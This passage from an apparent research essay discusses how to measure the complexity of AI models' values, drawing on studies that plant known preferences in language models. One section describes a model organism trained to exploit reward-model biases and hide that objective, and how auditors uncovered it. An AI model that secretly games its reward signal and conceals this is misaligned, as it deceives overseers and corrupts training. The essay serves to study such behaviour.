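is a possible explanation of its behaviour.

Suppose a chatbot has made a mistake and can either admit it or hide it. Three very different agents would all admit it.

| Agent | Score for admitting | Score for hiding | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | 1 | 0 | Takes the higher score |
| Minimizer of the opposite | −1 | 0 | Takes the lower score |
| Creature of habit | 0 | 0 | Always admits mistakes |

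The maximizer values candour, the minimizer values concealment but always does what it values least, and the creature of habit values nothing. The same construction works for any behaviour, however complicated. If R gives 1 point to whatever the agent does in each situation and 0 to everything else, the agent maximizes R.

An obvious response is to prefer the shortest explanation, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't pick out the sensible one. Every pair that fits contains enough information to reproduce the policy, so no pair can be much shorter than the policy's own shortest description. Each agent in the table needs only that description and a few lines of code. For the creature of habit, written (p_π, 0),

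K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(p, R) + c

for every pair (p, R) that fits, where K is Kolmogorov complexity and c is a small constant in any reasonable programming language. The same bound holds for the other two agents. Reversing both parts of a sensible explanation also takes only a few bits, so length cannot distinguish an agent's goals from their exact opposites.

The sensible explanation is probably longer than these three, because it also has to specify which actions were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this without proving it. One of their examples is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for something. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of someone's preferences would have to include such details.

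Changing the definition of simplicity doesn't help much. Penalizing only the length of the goal favours the creature of habit, and penalizing only the length of the planner favours the maximizer. Requiring the two parts to have similar lengths excludes all three agents but allows mixtures, such as an agent that acts from habit in half of situations and pursues a goal in the rest.

This matters for value complexity because the same behaviour is compatible with goals of very different lengths. Suppose the shortest description of a chatbot's verdicts takes 500 bits. If the chatbot acts purely from habit, its goal is empty and all 500 bits belong to the planner, whereas if it is a maximizer, nearly all of them belong to the goal. Rule lists and program lengths avoid this ambiguity by describing the verdicts themselves, but a researcher still needs a reason to attribute the verdicts' complexity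 to values rather than to habits or errors.

### Assumptions and internal evidence

Armstrong and Mindermann think added assumptions can narrow down which values could explain a given behavior. People often agree about what somebody wants and when that person is being irrational, so they must share some assumptions about which goals are likely and which ways of pursuing them are reasonable. A researcher studying a chatbot might assume, for instance, that an answer is a mistake if the chatbot reverses it when asked again.

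Evidence from inside the agent can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand that only two particular cards could beat, but Bob has been playing confidently. Alice calls. She may want his money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and infer from his confidence that he has those cards. These goals are opposites, but both lead her to call. Her algorithm would show which goal she has. If she wants the money, it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is above 50%, whereas if she wants to flatter Bob, it estimates the chance from his behaviour and calls if it is below 50%.

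This requires knowing what the variables in Alice's algorithm stand for. Nobody labels the variables in a neural network, so researchers have to infer what they mean using probes and steering, which can give wrong answers.

Researchers can instead choose the considerations in advance, train a model to follow them and see which measures find them. Small checks of this kind have already used synthetic judges that add considerations perfectly and artificial preferences for cats, but they did not involve training a network. Armstrong and Mindermann's result still partly applies, since a trained model could follow a planted rule out of habit. But researchers would know which considerations should affect the model's choices and how they should combine, which is what most of the measures try to find.

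### Five random weights

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, planted known preferences in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They made up preferences for 100 characters, each of whom faced one kind of decision. Macbeth chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The two options always differed on the same five attributes, and the team drew a weight ω for each attribute at random from −100 to 100. The character chose the option with the higher total

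ω₁x₁ + ω₂x₂ + … + ω₅x₅,

where each x is the option's value on one attribute, scaled by that attribute's range.

Suppose Macbeth's weights are 80 for ceiling height and −40 for floor area, and two condos differ only in these two features. The first condo's ceiling is higher by a quarter of the range, which adds 20 points to its score. Its floor area is larger by three quarters of the range, which subtracts 30. Macbeth therefore chooses the second condo. Most people would prefer a larger condo, so a model could not infer these weights from common sense.

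Each model's training data contained 50 choices per character, or 5,000 altogether, but not the weights. Plunkett and colleagues then gave it 50 new choices per character and fitted a logistic regression to its answers. The recovered weights correlated with the planted ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini. Even perfect choices would probably have given a correlation below 1, because doubling all five of a character's weights doesn't change any of that character's choices.

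In separate conversations, the team asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute. The reported weights correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with those recovered from the models' choices, compared with 0.10 and −0.01 for the original models' guesses. After the models were trained on correct reports for half of the characters, the correlations for the other half were 0.74 and 0.75. This training also made the models better at reporting preferences that nobody had planted. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that the models might be retrieving a stored fact about themselves instead of monitoring how they decide. Accurate reports would be useful for measuring complexity in both cases.

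Accurate reports can take much longer to develop than the preferences they describe. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with five sizes of the open model Qwen3. At an early checkpoint, the weights implied by the choices of the largest model (32 billion parameters) correlated with the planted weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with the implied weights at only 0.25. Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. The smaller models learned to choose about as well, but their reports did not improve in the same way, and two of them ended up with reports that correlated negatively with the weights implied by their choices.

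The difference seems to depend partly on where the network stores its preferences. When Atkinson and colleagues trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of a medium-sized model's 40 layers, its reports became markedly more accurate. A chatbot may therefore list its values incorrectly even if it applies them consistently.

These models could almost be used to test factor counting, but neither team tried to count factors. The regressions started from the right five attributes, and the models only had to put a number on each. A counting test would describe every option by many more attributes, give most of them no weight, and check whether a method discards them. It would also need a minimum size for the other weights. When weights are random, one in ten falls between −10 and 10, so about 41% of characters have at least one attribute that hardly matters. A method that found only four factors for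 such a character would be nearly right.

Describing the planted preferences as "five factors" also understates their complexity. Each model has to learn 100 sets of five weights and choose among them according to the character, which makes the character a context-dependent factor. At eight bits each, the 500 weights would take 4,000 bits. A researcher who tested only Macbeth's choices would find just five of the weights.

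### Dozens of quirks or one aim

Researchers can also use planted values to test whether a measure can find a single aim behind many behaviours. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit the biases of reward models, which score a chatbot's responses during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what it had learned. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them discovered the hidden objective.

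In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B. They first trained it on invented documents that attributed 52 biases to reward models, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate and penalizing health advice that sends people to a doctor. They then trained it on pairs of responses to favour the one that exploited more of the biases. Finally, they trained it not to reveal any of this.

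The resulting model appears to have dozens of unrelated quirks. It writes that July has "31.0 days", puts chocolate in unsuitable recipes, recommends films to people who didn't ask and encourages users to vote. A method that extracts rules would list these habits separately, and it might miss many of them because they apply to only a small share of conversations. The habits make sense together as attempts to get a high score from a reward model.

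However, knowing the aim does not make the description much shorter. To predict the chocolate from "get a high score", a reader would also need to know what the documents claim about reward models, and 52 beliefs take about as many bits to write down as 52 habits. The description still contains that information, but lists it under the model's beliefs instead of its values, much as information can be shifted between goal and planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

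The two descriptions lead to different predictions about biases that the model never practised exploiting. The training on pairs left out five of the biases that the documents had described. After this training, the model exploited those five more often, which we would expect if it had a single aim, but not if the training had only taught separate habits.

When the team trained another version to imitate the high-scoring responses, it exploited the practised biases more often than before but the held-out ones less often. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that some of the imitated responses didn't exploit the held-out biases where they could have. A researcher who tested only the practised biases could have mistaken this version for one with the general aim.

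A stricter test used biases that were not in the documents. The researchers added a news article mentioning a new preference to the prompt, and checked whether the model catered to that preference more when the article attributed it to a reward model than to someone else, such as a mathematician. For the Llama model, the difference was small and could have been due to chance. For the original model, based on Claude Haiku, the difference grew by 11 percentage points over training. The evidence for a general aim is therefore weaker in the replication, where the Llama model may mostly have learned to exploit the particular biases it had read about.

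The team also found a feature in the Llama model's activations that was active both when the model read the documents and when it exploited several biases. This suggests a common mechanism, but the evidence is only correlational, and in the original Llama the same feature responds mainly to scientific and technical text.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to get the Llama model to describe the behaviours it had learned. They added a small set of weights, trained on other models with known behaviours, that makes a model produce such descriptions. Over 100 questions, the model's answers described 16 of the 52 behaviours, compared with two without the added weights, but none mentioned trying to please a reward model. A researcher who counted values from these answers would have found 16, although the developers had tried to plant only one.

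### One, five and twenty factors

*Pando*, by Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), is the closest thing so far to a validation study for complexity measures. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by following random decision trees. Each tree used between one and four of the ten fields that described a case. A tree with d fields contains 2^d − 1 questions, because each branch can have its own thresholds, so going from three fields to four raises the count from 7 to 15. In general, context dependence lengthens the description faster than it adds factors.

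Another language model saw ten decisions by one of the trained models and had to predict the rest. When a trained model had learned to explain itself truthfully, asking it for explanations worked at least as well as examining its internals. When it had learned to give false explanations or none, tools that trace each field's influence on the answer improved accuracy by three to five percentage points. Sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues scored the predictions and the choice of fields, but researchers could use the same models to test whether a measure ranks trees correctly by complexity.

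To check the measures, a study could plant one, five or twenty factors, with weights that either stay the same everywhere or differ across ten settings. Every case would describe two options by the same twenty attributes, so that the wording wouldn't reveal how many of them mattered. The researchers would choose the relevant attributes and their weights at random, keep the weights well away from zero, and train each model only on choices. Training ten models for each of the six designs would produce 60 models.

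The researchers can calculate how long each planted rule is. If k attributes matter and there are s settings, the rule takes about

log₂ C(20, k) + s · [1 + 8(k − 1)] bits.

C(20, k) is the number of ways to pick k attributes out of twenty. Only the ratios between weights affect the choices, so one weight in each setting can serve as the unit and needs only one bit, for its sign. Each of the other weights takes eight bits.

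| Factors | Same weights everywhere | Different weights in ten settings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 bits | 14 bits |
| 5 | 47 bits | 344 bits |
| 20 | 153 bits | 1,530 bits |

Five factors with changing weights take more than twice as many bits to describe as twenty factors with fixed weights. A good measure of description length should therefore rank the five-factor models above the twenty-factor models, while a good method for counting factors should rank them lower. The researchers should state in advance which order they expect from each measure, and whoever applies the measures should not know how the models were made.

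Some measures should not recover either order. Within any one setting, all 60 models should score high on a test of coherence, and a probe for a single preference direction may also succeed on all of them. If either result rose or fell with complexity, the most likely reason would be that some models had learned their rules better than others.

The study would also expose mistakes that are hard to detect in an ordinary chatbot. For example, factor analysis of the ten models that each have one fixed factor would probably pick up the differences between the models and find several dimensions. A regression that ignored the settings could make the opposite mistake. If an attribute counts in favour of an option in half of the settings and against it in the other half, its average weight may be close to zero even though it strongly affects every choice. A harder version of the study would hide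 some of the attributes from whoever runs the regression, since nobody has a complete list for a real chatbot.

Before comparing the measures, the researchers would have to check what each model had learned. A model trained on a 1,530-bit rule might learn a shorter approximation, and a measure that gave a shorter rule would then be correct. Zhong and colleagues kept only models that matched their planted trees in more than 95% of new cases. Applying the same threshold would help here, as would running a large regression on all twenty attributes in each setting to estimate the weights the model actually uses.

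### What it would cost

Plunkett and colleagues used ten training choices for every planted weight. At that rate, the largest rules, with 200 weights, would each need 2,000 choices, but reaching 95% accuracy would probably take many more. Zhong and colleagues trained each model on 100,000 examples. Using that many for all 60 models would require six million examples, which a short program could generate.

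Training 60 models is feasible given that Pando trained 720, although those had only 2 billion parameters each. A test of self-reports might need larger models, because only the largest Qwen3 model came to report its planted weights accurately under ordinary training. The models' internals would also have to be accessible for probing, which rules out GPT-4o.

Searching for short programs would probably take the most compute, so the researchers could start with one model from each design and search the rest only if the results looked promising.

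### Whether planted values resemble acquired ones

A measure could pass this test and still fail on values that a model acquired in ordinary training. Researchers usually plant values by briefly training a finished model on one narrow kind of example. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that this can make the values unusually easy to find. The study compared models' activations from before and after such training as they processed the first few words of unrelated web pages. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the difference corresponded to words such as "culinary". An AI investigator given these differences was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as one that could only chat with the models. Mixing unrelated text into the training removed most of the traces.

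In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks, including a preference for Italian food. Although they adjusted the training so that different versions showed each quirk about equally often, tools that read activations worked much better on some versions than on others. The quirks were often hardest to find when the team had worked them into the data for the model's ordinary preference training. Probes and other internal measures are therefore the most likely to do misleadingly well on planted values. Measures that rely only on choices should be less sensitive to how the values were planted.

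Narrow training can also make values harder to find by damaging the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that 80 of the Pando models had become worse at ordinary conversation and that their reasoning on mathematics problems was easy to tell apart from the original model's. Retraining them on pairs of better and worse responses repaired much of this damage. A tool that translates intermediate activations into words improved most at revealing the planted rules in the models whose general abilities recovered most.

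Zhong and colleagues argue that methods that struggle with simple planted rules are unlikely to work on realistic models. That is plausible, but a method might also fail because the training that planted the rule damaged the model. The validation study should therefore check each model's general abilities before attributing a failure to the measure.

Planted values also coexist with those the model already has. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes three models trained to serve either the user, an automated grader or OpenAI's leadership. The model meant to serve the user still claimed to serve the leadership on 7% of questions and the grader on 5%. Earlier versions sometimes reasoned that system instructions outrank the user's, which was not in the training data. A model with one planted factor may likewise have many others from before the planting. *An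 Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) reports that narrowly trained models often contradict themselves when asked the same thing repeatedly. This inconsistency could make their values look more complex than they are.

Attributes such as price and noise would interfere less with a model's existing values, but they are poor substitutes for moral attributes such as honesty and harm. Random weights on moral attributes would be more realistic, but about half of the weights on harm would favour causing it, which could lead to emergent misalignment. Researchers could avoid this by always making harm count against an option and choosing only the size of its weight at random.

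The most realistic approach would be to plant the factors during a model's ordinary training, as Szablewski and colleagues did with a small model whose training data is public. This would be more expensive, and the planted rules would still be weighted sums of attributes that vary independently. Measures that pass should therefore also be tested on other kinds of rules, such as Zhong and colleagues' decision trees, and on cases in which lies and broken promises tend to occur together.
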